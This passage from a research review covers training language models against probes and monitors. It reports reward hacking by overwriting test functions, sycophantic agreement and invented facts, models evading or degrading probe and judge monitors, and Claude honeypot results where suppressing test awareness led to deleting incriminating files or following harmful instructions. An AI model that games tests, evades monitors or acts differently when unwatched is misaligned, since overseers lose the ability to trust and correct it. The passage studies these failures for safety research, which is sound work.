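| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
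| After counting the claims it corrected or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

Using the trained model without the probes would give only the 10 points. The 35 points come from inserting corrections and retractions while the model is still writing, which makes its later claims more accurate. The model also makes about 59 claims per answer instead of 63, but at an unchanged error rate this would remove only about one false claim.

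Much of the in-context effect does not need training. According to Goodfire's own summary, inserting the original model's corrections is enough to produce a 24.9% reduction. With the same probes, the original model reaches about 31% when the claims it corrects or withdraws are also counted. Training and extra sampling add the other 27 points. The extra sampling, in which the model writes 32 candidate responses to a flagged claim and the reward probes help pick one, accounts for only one or two of those points.

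The final 13 points are a net figure, because the trained model resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but also changed or withdrew 0.9 correct ones. When the classification probe wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original model kept it 29–44% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This is unsurprising, because the published rules award points for successful corrections and retractions but none for keeping a claim. Giving up correct claims does little harm when there is about one false alarm per answer, but it would do much more if the classification probe were less accurate.

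The cost savings are larger than the gains in accuracy. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost roughly $3,818, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, about 90 times as much. The probe figure doesn't include the cost of getting Gemini's verdicts on millions of claims and hundreds of thousands of interventions, which were used to train the probes. Goodfire's summary gives about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's higher figure for the rewards alone.

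### Whether the probes still worked

The two monitoring probes, which find and flag claims, caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's, with about the same number of false alarms. If they had stopped working after training, that would have been a sign of damage. The probes selected the claims used in training but did not score the model's responses, so training put less pressure on them than on the reward probes.

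Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on activations from both the trained model and the original, and used each set of readings to choose among 32 candidate responses to a flagged claim. With either set, about 55% of the chosen responses resolved the error, which suggests that training did not disturb the representations enough to change which responses were chosen.

That comparison doesn't show that the choices were equally good before and after training. Choosing from 32 candidates instead of taking a single response raised the share of resolved errors from 17% to 31% in the original model, but only from 52% to 55% in the trained model. The trained model's candidates may have resembled each other more. Alternatively, training may have left mostly errors that the probes cannot detect, which would make the probes less useful even though the representations were intact. Measuring each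 reward probe's AUROC on responses written before and after training would help separate these explanations.

Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final answers with the same instructions it used to label the probes' training data. If Gemini systematically accepts a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes learn to reward such corrections, the model learns to write them, and Gemini counts them as successes. The team checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk, but a different grader would provide a stronger check.

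Scores on ten standard tests changed little. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the training doesn't seem to have made the answers noticeably worse in other ways. But when corrections were inserted, repeated or severe interventions occasionally made the text degenerate.

### Goodfire's interest and Silico

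Goodfire has a financial interest in this result. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article for TIME, reports that the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion and rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises the 90-fold cost saving alongside Silico, its platform for training and debugging models. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that the platform began as an internal tool and costs businesses $1,000 per user a month.

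Reproducing *Features as Rewards* in Silico would test whether the company's software can repeat the company's procedure. It would not be an independent replication, and if Gemini again graded all the answers, the shared-grader problem would remain. The most useful replication would come from another team that used human fact-checkers or a different model as the grader.

In the wider dispute over training on internals, the LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* suggests that Goodfire's programme is an instance of the "most forbidden technique".

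### Was honesty easier to learn than fooling the probe?

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe. Their company's summary makes the stronger claim that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't establish this, because the probe read a frozen copy of the model, so training didn't reward the model for changing its own representations. The model's alternative to behaving honestly was to write false corrections that the probe accepted.

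| | Cundy and Gleave | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the probe affects training | Through labels, which train a reward model | Directly, as the main part of the reward |
| Most that honest behaviour can earn | 1 | 0.95 for a true correction, 0.62 for a retraction |
| Most that fooling the probe can earn | 2 | 0.95 for a false correction |
| Outcome | Mostly honest or mostly deceptive, depending on detection rate, algorithm and KL penalty | Fewer false claims, with many failed corrections |

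In the lie-detector study, a successful lie always received more reward than the truth, so training produced honesty only when such lies were hard to find or the KL penalty kept the model away from them. Gemma had a similar incentive only when it did not know the right answer, because otherwise a true correction could receive as much reward as a false one. When it did not know, an honest retraction with p = 0.9 received at most 0.585, so a confident guess received more whenever its average probe score exceeded 0.585. The reward for retractions fell further as λ rose.

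The course of training fits this account. After 60 steps, the model resolved 53% of the false claims that the probes caught, almost entirely by retracting them. By step 96 it resolved only 31%, because retractions had fallen from 50% to 21% while successful corrections had risen only from 3% to 10%. The drop in retractions is probably due to λ, which lowers the reward for retractions when they exceed 40%. By step 360 the model was back to resolving 52% of the claims, correcting 17% and retracting 36%.

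Gemma quickly learned to admit mistakes but was much slower to learn to supply the right fact. Neither trend shows how often the correction probe gave high scores to wrong corrections. Comparing the probe's average score with the share of corrections that a separate grader accepts would show this, if done at each stage of training. If the score kept rising while the accepted share did not, the model would be learning to write corrections that score well on the probe without being right.

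More recent work from Goodfire supports reading the signal from a frozen model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models to give fewer harmful replies. Rewards from a fixed direction in a frozen copy led to less harmful output, at the same level of usefulness, than rewards from probes that the team kept updating during training. The fixed-direction rewards also left the trained model easier to monitor. Freezing may not account for the whole advantage, because the fixed direction was the difference between group averages, while the other rewards came from trained probes.

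## Training experiments that track damage to probes and other monitors

Running a probe on a frozen copy of the model keeps drift out of the reward but adds computation. Running it on the model being trained takes less computation, but that model's activations change with every update. Wong and colleagues used the second method and measured both the damage to their probes and the change in the model's behaviour. Two other teams checked how training affected monitors that were not used in it.

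### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using 16 replies per prompt. They repeated each setup with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. The project took 670 runs.

| Task | What the designers wanted | Loophole | How the model hacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass the tests | The model can overwrite the function that runs the tests | Passes without solving the problem |
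| Medical chat | The answer a physician gave | Half credit for agreeing with a patient who suggests a wrong diagnosis | Agrees with the patient |
| Biography | A detailed and accurate paragraph | Detail counts twice in the reward | Invents facts |

A hack never earns more reward than a fully successful honest reply in these tasks. The model hacks because succeeding honestly is hard. In the biography task, training without a monitor raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

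The team trained its probes on data from outside the tasks, such as examples of deception for the coding task. The alternative monitor was a large language model, Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge. In the basic design, a flagged reply lost as many points as a correct one would earn. Most coding runs still ended in hacking with either monitor.

### Why random errors did less harm

As described earlier, simulated monitors with random errors did better than real ones of similar accuracy. We can extend the arithmetic behind that comparison to the real monitors by using the rates the team measured before training.

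| Monitor for the coding task | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest replies flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, a hack earns 0.75 points more than an honest attempt, while under the judge the two earn almost the same. The judge should therefore have suppressed hacking better than the 70% monitor if it had kept its initial accuracy, but it did no better. Its accuracy fell by 43% during training in the three judge runs the team examined. A simulated monitor cannot lose accuracy this way, because its errors are random.

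The comparison is less clear for the probe. It missed half the hacks from the start, so hacking earned more reward than honest programming even before the model had adapted. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of good cases but flagged nearly 10% of honest programs. The probe's weak initial performance could explain much of its failure, although the model also evaded it.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came before representation drift, which began once hacking was already common. The drift reached an average of −0.24 on a probe scale from 0 to 1. A team that looked only at the final model would see both and could easily blame drift for a failure that began before it.

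Four judges had fairly similar accuracy on saved examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model could solve 19.4% of problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but harmed GLM 5.1. The evasion described earlier, which carried over to three other judges, occurred in the Qwen3 235B runs and lowered those judges' accuracy by 30–34%.

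A better probe prevented hacking more reliably than it prevented drift. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to replies from three runs in which the model had learned to hack, and it reached an AUROC of 0.983 on the coding task. They then repeated training from the start with this probe as the penalty. Neither hacking nor drift occurred with the same three seeds. The probe also suppressed hacking with the other seven seeds, but drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the weaker probe. Developers could seldom copy the same-seed reruns, because they would have to let a large training run go wrong, label the results, and run it again with the data in the same order.

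### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

The team needed a way to compare penalties of different sizes and forms. It defined *monitor reward dominance* as the average over the first 20 training steps of

|monitor penalty| / (|reward for format| + |reward for correctness|)

Early in training the model solves about 20% of the coding problems. If all its programs compile, it earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points on average. A monitor that flags 10% of replies and deducts 3 points for each takes away 0.3 points on average, so its dominance is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27. Doubling the penalty, or lowering the threshold until the monitor flags 20% of replies, doubles the dominance to about 0.55.

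Setups with higher dominance had fewer runs that ended in hacking (r = −0.65), but their probes' scores on the same text drifted further down (r = −0.24, with downward drift counted as negative). Dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only about 6% of the variation in drift.

A larger penalty suppresses hacking because it lowers the net reward for a hack. It also makes probe scores account for more of the difference in reward between replies, even when all the replies are honest, so training favours low scores whether or not they reflect less hacking. Small or rare penalties had neither effect, and the model learned to hack despite them without first learning to evade the monitor.

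The strongest setup deducted points in proportion to the probe's score, so almost every reply lost something, and gave the penalty twice the weight of a correct answer. From the start, the average penalty was close to the full reward for a correct answer, which left little incentive to solve anything. Four of the ten runs collapsed, meaning the model stopped making real attempts at the problems. Drift averaged −0.62 across the runs that collapsed under probes. Wong and colleagues counted collapsed runs as hacking because the model had in effect satisfied the monitor instead of doing the task.

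### Dropping flagged replies

A developer can also use the monitor to discard flagged replies instead of penalising them, which the study calls screening. These replies contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, but the KL penalty still applies to them.

If a model writes four programs for one problem, GRPO compares each program's reward with the average of the four and makes that program more or less likely according to the difference. It also rescales the differences, which does not change their signs.

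| Program | Reward before monitoring | Push under a 3-point penalty | Push under screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Hack, flagged | 3.5 | −1.5 | None |
| Hack, missed | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

The penalty pushes training to make replies with high probe scores less likely. Screening discards flagged replies and rewards the rest only for task performance, which probably explains why drift disappeared in the screened probe runs. But under both methods, training reinforces a hack that the monitor misses as much as it reinforces a correct program. Screening therefore cannot prevent semantic evasion, and some screened runs did end in hacking. Screening brought no benefit for judges.

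Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs when the team screened replies with the true labels, which is equivalent to using a perfect monitor. A reply counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and did not also solve the problem. Replies that overwrote the tests but contained a correct solution stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so overwriting became more common. Screening only removed hacks from the data, so it did not discourage overwriting as a penalty would have. The team therefore recommends combining screening with a sensitive monitor that also discards many replies that come close to being hacks.

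### Damage without any misbehaviour

In one run with a sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, so the run looked like a complete success. The probe flagged about 60% of replies at the start, all of them false alarms, and almost none by the end. The average drift was −0.2.

The probe had become more accurate on the model's own replies, but the share of saved hacking examples from other runs that it caught fell from 89% before training to 48% afterwards. If the model had later started to hack, the probe would have missed about half of the cases, and nothing in the model's replies would have given warning. This was a single run, but it shows why a developer who uses a live probe to penalise a model should keep a fixed set of bad examples and rescore them during training, even if the model's behaviour looks good.

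### The improved designs

Wong and colleagues applied the lessons from the coding task to the other two. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used the probes for screening instead of penalties, and switched to a more capable judge.

The evidence for using easier problems came from the coding task, where, without any monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of the runs on the easiest ones. More honest attempts succeed on easier problems, which gives the model more correct replies to learn from. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

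| Task and monitor | Basic penalty | Improved design, change in hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

All changes are relative to training without a monitor. In both medical results, hacking fell to the level of a model that never had the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge version did not measurably lower it.

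The medical probe did this despite being a poor classifier, with an AUROC of 0.65. At its original threshold it caught only 18% of the sycophantic replies in a test set. At the lower threshold it caught 75%, but it also flagged 48% of the acceptable ones. That false positive rate would make it useless for raising alarms in a deployed product, but in training a false alarm only removes one example, and the model can write more.

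The biography probe had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.68, but was much less effective. It caught 68% of the bad examples in the test set but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. Screening and easier data, which helped elsewhere, made its results slightly worse. The model trained with it scored 0.88 for detail and 0.11 for correctness, almost the same as with no monitor.

The improved judge eliminated hacking on the biography task, but the study's definition of hacking there requires both very low correctness and very high detail. With this judge, the share of supported claims was 0.32, compared with 0.49 for a model trained without the loophole. The study concludes that none of its interventions removed hacking completely without some effect on performance. All its tasks also have known loopholes and clear labels, which developers often lack. The team used labelled examples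 from the medical and biography tasks to choose the thresholds.

### Monitors outside the training loop

Training against a monitor may damage it, so developers need other monitors that are held out of training. In July 2026, researchers at Aether Research tested whether held-out monitors stay reliable. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where the reward depended on one visible test, so a program could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. Each reply earned 1 point for passing, minus a monitor's suspicion score (from 0 to 1) times a weight of up to 1.

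The team trained the model against one of six monitors at a time and scored the results with all six. Four of the monitors were language model judges: a weaker model with an AUROC of 0.90 and a stronger one with 0.99, each judging the replies either with or without the trained model's chain of thought. The other two were probes, one trained on deception in general and one on hacks of these programming problems. Both probes read a frozen copy of the model, so any change in their accuracy came from the text.

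The researchers distinguish two kinds of damage. A monitor is evaded when hacks score lower than before, and degraded when it separates hacks from honest replies less well. Either can occur without the other, and they call for different responses.

In one of the runs, the stronger judge with access to the chain of thought started with a d′ of 3.75. A monitor would have this d′ if its scores for honest replies and hacks were each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 3.75. A threshold of 2.33 would then flag 1% of honest replies. The last two columns of the table show the effect of lowering all scores by 2.5 and of raising only the honest replies' scores by 2.5.

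| | Before training | Evaded, not degraded | Degraded, not evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, honest replies | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average score, hacks | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| d′ | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Hacks caught at the old threshold | 92% | 14% | 92% |
| Honest replies flagged at the old threshold | 1% | almost none | 57% |
| Hacks caught after resetting to 1% false positives | 92% | 92% | 14% |

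Lowering the threshold completely restores the evaded monitor, which seems broken before the change. The degraded monitor still catches the hacks but also flags most honest replies, and no threshold gives it both a low false positive rate and a high detection rate.

The last column corresponds to the run in which the researchers trained against the weaker judge and the stronger judge's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. This is equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810, using the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). The stronger judge still rated hacks as suspicious, but it had come to rate honest replies as suspicious too. The weaker judges were degraded and also evaded, as their scores on hacks fell towards zero. The two probes ended up giving similarly high scores to all replies, so they could no longer distinguish hacks from honest ones at all.

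The averages across runs are less striking and harder to explain. Most monitors degraded slightly even when training used no monitor, presumably because the replies had changed, so the researchers subtracted this amount from the other results. After this correction, training against a probe strongly degraded all the language-model judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weaker judge degraded the probes, but training against the stronger judge seemed to make most of the other monitors better at separating hacks from honest replies.

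These results are evidence against relying on a judge that reads text and a probe that reads activations to fail independently. They do not support a ranking of monitor pairs, because the study has only a few dozen runs with one model on one task, and many error bars are wide. The averages also leave out runs in which the hacking rate never exceeded 10%. In some cases the monitor used in training degraded less than the held-out ones, which the researchers cannot explain.

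They also estimated how closely the monitors' scores fell together. When the stronger judge's suspicion scores for hacks fell, the weaker judge's fell by at least as much. The stronger judge's score on such hacks often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, so estimates for larger drops are extrapolation. The result would be worrying if the stronger judge could be fooled completely. The monitors' scores were generally more closely linked for evasion than for degradation. If that pattern holds, held-out monitors will often remain useful after training, provided someone resets their thresholds.

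Monitors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so checking them several times during a run would catch some failures early. But if developers keep adjusting or restarting the run in response to those checks, they also start selecting for good scores on the held-out monitors.

### Toxicity training and held-out probes

Training can damage probes more when it doesn't use them. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B to reply less toxically to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. A text classifier ranked the replies in one version, and one or ten probes ranked them in the others. The researchers then measured the accuracy of held-out probes, which they had fitted earlier on separate examples, and of retrained probes, which they fitted to the model after DPO.

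| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies (23% before training) | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with the classifier did the most damage, even though the classifier did not use the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on a probe's rankings benefits from keeping the features the probe detects, because it must use them to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.

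Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The study used one random seed, and the toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so the classifier's advantage over ten probes amounts to four replies. Oddly, retrained probes did worse than old ones in the first row, even though they were trained on the new model's activations. A model that writes fewer toxic replies provides fewer examples for fitting and testing a probe, which may have made these figures less reliable.

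A second experiment put direct pressure on the representation by including the probe's score in the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. This made little difference to behaviour or detection. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the probe in the loss and to 38% without it. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, and retrained probes reached 0.973. The researchers think training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic replies together, so their order barely changed.

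The held-out probes came from the same dataset as the training probes and used the same labelling method. The probes' weights were quite different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but they could still miss the same replies. The experiment therefore tests a much weaker form of separation than Aether's comparison of probes with judges.

### Does a penalty add to drift?

Drift can also occur without a probe penalty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) reports large drift during ordinary reinforcement learning on a task similar to Aether's. General deception probes fell from an AUROC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 on hard-coded answers. The models had also become more likely to endorse hard-coding, so they may have stopped representing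 it as deceptive.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase the drift. This agrees with policy-gradient theory, in which no term pushes a fixed reply's activations away from the probe. Wong and colleagues disagree, arguing that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to make a model learn drift.

Several of their results suggest that the penalty contributed to the drift. Drift disappeared under screening, even though the model was learning the same task and sometimes the same hack. It was largest at the layer that the probe read and smaller at a nearby layer. Probes at an early layer showed none, and those at later layers moved slightly in the opposite direction. Drift also appeared in the run without hacking. But dominance correlated only weakly with drift, so the size of the penalty explains little of how much a probe will drift.

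The two teams used different tasks and models, and Wong and colleagues used a small KL weight of 0.001, which let training change their model more. Running both setups with and without the penalty, at several KL weights, would help settle the question. Other research has shown that models can learn to evade probes when training rewards evasion, but neither of these studies set out to reward it.

### What recalibration and refitting can restore

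Recalibrating a probe means keeping its weights and choosing a new threshold. Refitting means learning new weights from the changed model's activations. The example with two numbers per activation shows when each is enough. The old probe has weights (2, −1) and b = −2.5.

| Change in training | Honest and deceptive averages | Old probe's scores | What restores the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | −2.5 and 2.5 | – |
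| Everything shifts by (−2, 0) | (−1, 2) and (1, 1) | −6.5 and −1.5 | A new threshold of −4 |
| Everything rotates by 90 degrees | (−2, 1) and (−1, 3) | −7.5 and −7.5 | New weights of (1, 2) |
| Both groups end up at the same point | (2, 1.5) and (2, 1.5) | 0 and 0 | Nothing |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, contains examples of both the shift and the rotation. The team started with versions of Llama and Mistral that readily complied with harmful requests, and used probes in the loss to make them less harmful. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, its loss went to zero but the models remained harmful. The scores for harmful and harmless text had both fallen below the fixed threshold, and the two groups were still separable. A newly trained linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama,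 compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

The researchers then refitted the probe after every update to the model. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over the run, and this time the models became less harmful. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. However, the less harmful models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their replies were disrupted text, especially from Mistral.

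Fel and colleagues at Goodfire did better with a fixed direction than with probes they kept updating, which seems to conflict with this result. But their fixed direction read a frozen copy of the model, so it could not go out of date. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, only the probe was fixed, and training put direct pressure on the model's representations to change. Taufeeque and colleagues report that refitting probes during reinforcement learning made little difference to honesty, as one would expect if indirect pressure is less likely to shift the representations away from what the probe detects.

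Refitting normally requires labelled examples. A team can avoid this if it still has the original model, by running the same unlabelled texts through both models and finding a matrix A and a vector c such that

original activation ≈ A × new activation + c

An affine map, which can combine shifts, rotations and changes of scale, translates the activations so that the old probe can work on them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that such a map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases it tested. It also describes a different failure, in which training removed the information from the activations, so newly fitted probes lost accuracy too and a map could not recover it.

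None of these repairs solves semantic evasion by itself. An affine map recovers roughly the score a frozen copy would have given, and the original probe already scored the missed replies low. A new probe can learn to catch them only if its training data include correctly labelled examples, so someone has to recognise such replies first. Wong and colleagues could do this by running hidden tests, but there may be no such test for a subtle lie.

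The good AUROC figures after refitting have the same limitation. For harmfulness, the Zurich and Tübingen team fitted and tested its new probes on labelled replies from an existing dataset, not on text the trained models wrote. The figures show that the models still represented the difference between those harmful and harmless texts. A dishonesty probe also transferred poorly to the benchmark the team used to measure honesty. Its AUROC was 0.98–0.99 on examples like those it had learned from, but on the benchmark it was 0.73 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards, depending on the probes used in training.

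## Published model assessments: probes as standing evaluations

A developer that compares successive models has to refit its probes for every release, because each new model has its own activations. Anthropic has published several rounds of measurements of its models' internal representations in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The first round was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when Anthropic recommended making audits of these representations a standard part of pre-release safety testing.

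The cards are observational evidence. Anthropic describes its own products and decides what to publish. It also changes many things at once between models, so a difference between two cards can have several causes.

Most of the repeated measurements concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results will poorly predict how it behaves in real use.

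### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found and suppressed internal representations of the idea "this is a test", then checked whether the model behaved worse. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic extended this experiment to tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. A knowledge test can show whether a model holds back when it recognises an evaluation. Anthropic also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it.

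By April 2026, the card for Claude Mythos Preview had a section on "recurring methods". Anthropic had begun large-scale monitoring of activations in reinforcement learning records, looking for signs that the model was thinking about a grader without mentioning one. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

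The newest card, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers a model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 under two names. According to the card, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations.

| Measurement | Models | What stayed fixed or changed | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "this is a test" | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 14 directions for Sonnet 4.5, with strengths tuned by hand; the same three directions for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Some misbehaviour increases modestly |
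| Estimating unspoken awareness | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.2 | For Mythos 5.2, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 6 | Mythos 5.2 scores higher than three earlier models |
| Tracking learned features | Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview | A new set of features for each model | In Sonnet 4.5, features for fake content grew during training |
| Emotion probes | Mythos Preview | Used alongside the model's self-reports and behaviour | The most psychologically settled model so far |

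The layer also seems to have changed between models. Anthropic described the layer for Sonnet 4.5 as the middle one, while the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability* puts the one for Mythos Preview about two thirds of the way through. Because the features were new as well, a higher reading in Mythos Preview would not by itself mean that it represented a concept more strongly than Sonnet 4.5 did.

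These measurements are only one input to Anthropic's overall judgement. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other laboratories also repeat measurements, but none of the examples described so far uses internal representations to compare models. Google DeepMind's misuse probes run continuously on Gemini's traffic to screen users' requests. OpenAI used the same measure on several models to check how well monitors could use their reasoning, but that measure relied on the written chain of thought.

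### Finding and suppressing test awareness

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found ten of its 14 directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and b is a fixed starting point. Training pushes most of the amounts aᵢ to zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

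Anthropic trained the autoencoder on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots' activations about as well. This let Anthropic use the same features to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On several tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. For one set of tests, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about testing could not explain the growth. Features changed little on ordinary documents.

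The other four directions came from pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as talking with a user. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first's gives a direction for "testing". To suppress a direction, Anthropic steered the model the opposite way at every token.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

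| Test | Mentioned a test, no edit | Misbehaved, no edit | Misbehaved, awareness suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features at the same strength on the honeypots. These reduced mentions of testing less than the studied directions did, and caused no misbehaviour. Random features are a better control than random directions because real text activates them. But they match the strength of only the ten feature directions. The four directions from prompt pairs kept their own lengths, so their effects could partly reflect stronger steering.

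The top rate of 8–9% also comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at strengths that Anthropic chose to maximise the visible effect without making the text incoherent. The same direction would probably give a lower rate on a new set of honeypots.

### How much the suppression test adds

For estimating behaviour in real use, the informative honeypots are those the model did not recognise as tests. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of 100 honeypots, but fewer than 20 of its replies contained no remark about testing. Even if it recognised none of those as tests, zero misbehaviour in 20 cases only rules out rates above about 14%, compared with about 3% for all 100 by the 3/n rule used earlier for false alarms. Suppression can create more cases in which the model does not recognise the test.

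Suppressing a "testing" direction may do more than reduce a model's awareness of being tested. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 worked at a company and had been sharing its employer's techniques with students. Without steering, it refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test contributed to the refusal. But the model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which was unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may have impaired its reasoning. A direction could also combine test awareness with good behaviour, in which case suppressing it would remove both.

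Anthropic ran the same experiment on an earlier snapshot. Suppressing test awareness caused more misbehaviour in the snapshot than in the final model, and the snapshot's misbehaviour rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. If test awareness were the only reason the final model behaved well, suppressing it should have brought back much of the earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore concludes that training improved behaviour partly through test awareness and partly in other ways.

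In a further check without steering, Anthropic took ten replies from the earlier snapshot to each honeypot and used four features to predict which replies would contain misbehaviour. Among replies that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain little of the natural variation in misbehaviour, even though steering with some of them can change behaviour.

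In longer conversations, another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour across 50 scenarios. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of misbehaviour more than suppressing random features did. For example, Sonnet 4.5 kept a mine running at full production after learning that its runoff was poisoning villagers. Most of the increase was in following harmful instructions. No edit made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

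In the test on Opus 4.6, suppressing the directions also mainly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than its test results suggest, or suspicion that a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Mowshowitz thinks finding out which is right should not be very difficult. One way would be to suppress the same directions on recorded requests from real users attempting misuse. If the model complied more often there too, the second explanation would gain support.

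For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reused three directions from the Mythos Preview test and found a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception and important omissions than in previous models. Reusing the directions made this comparison possible, but the same amount of steering may not remove the same share of awareness in each model. Dividing the change in misbehaviour by the change in a separate measure of awareness would make the comparison fairer.

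### The measure of awareness in Mythos 5.2

An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scores it for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

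These figures are easy to mistake for the share of transcripts in which a model recognised a test. Transcripts with awareness that influenced nothing score at most 5 and don't count, so the reported share is

share with awareness × share of those in which it influenced a choice

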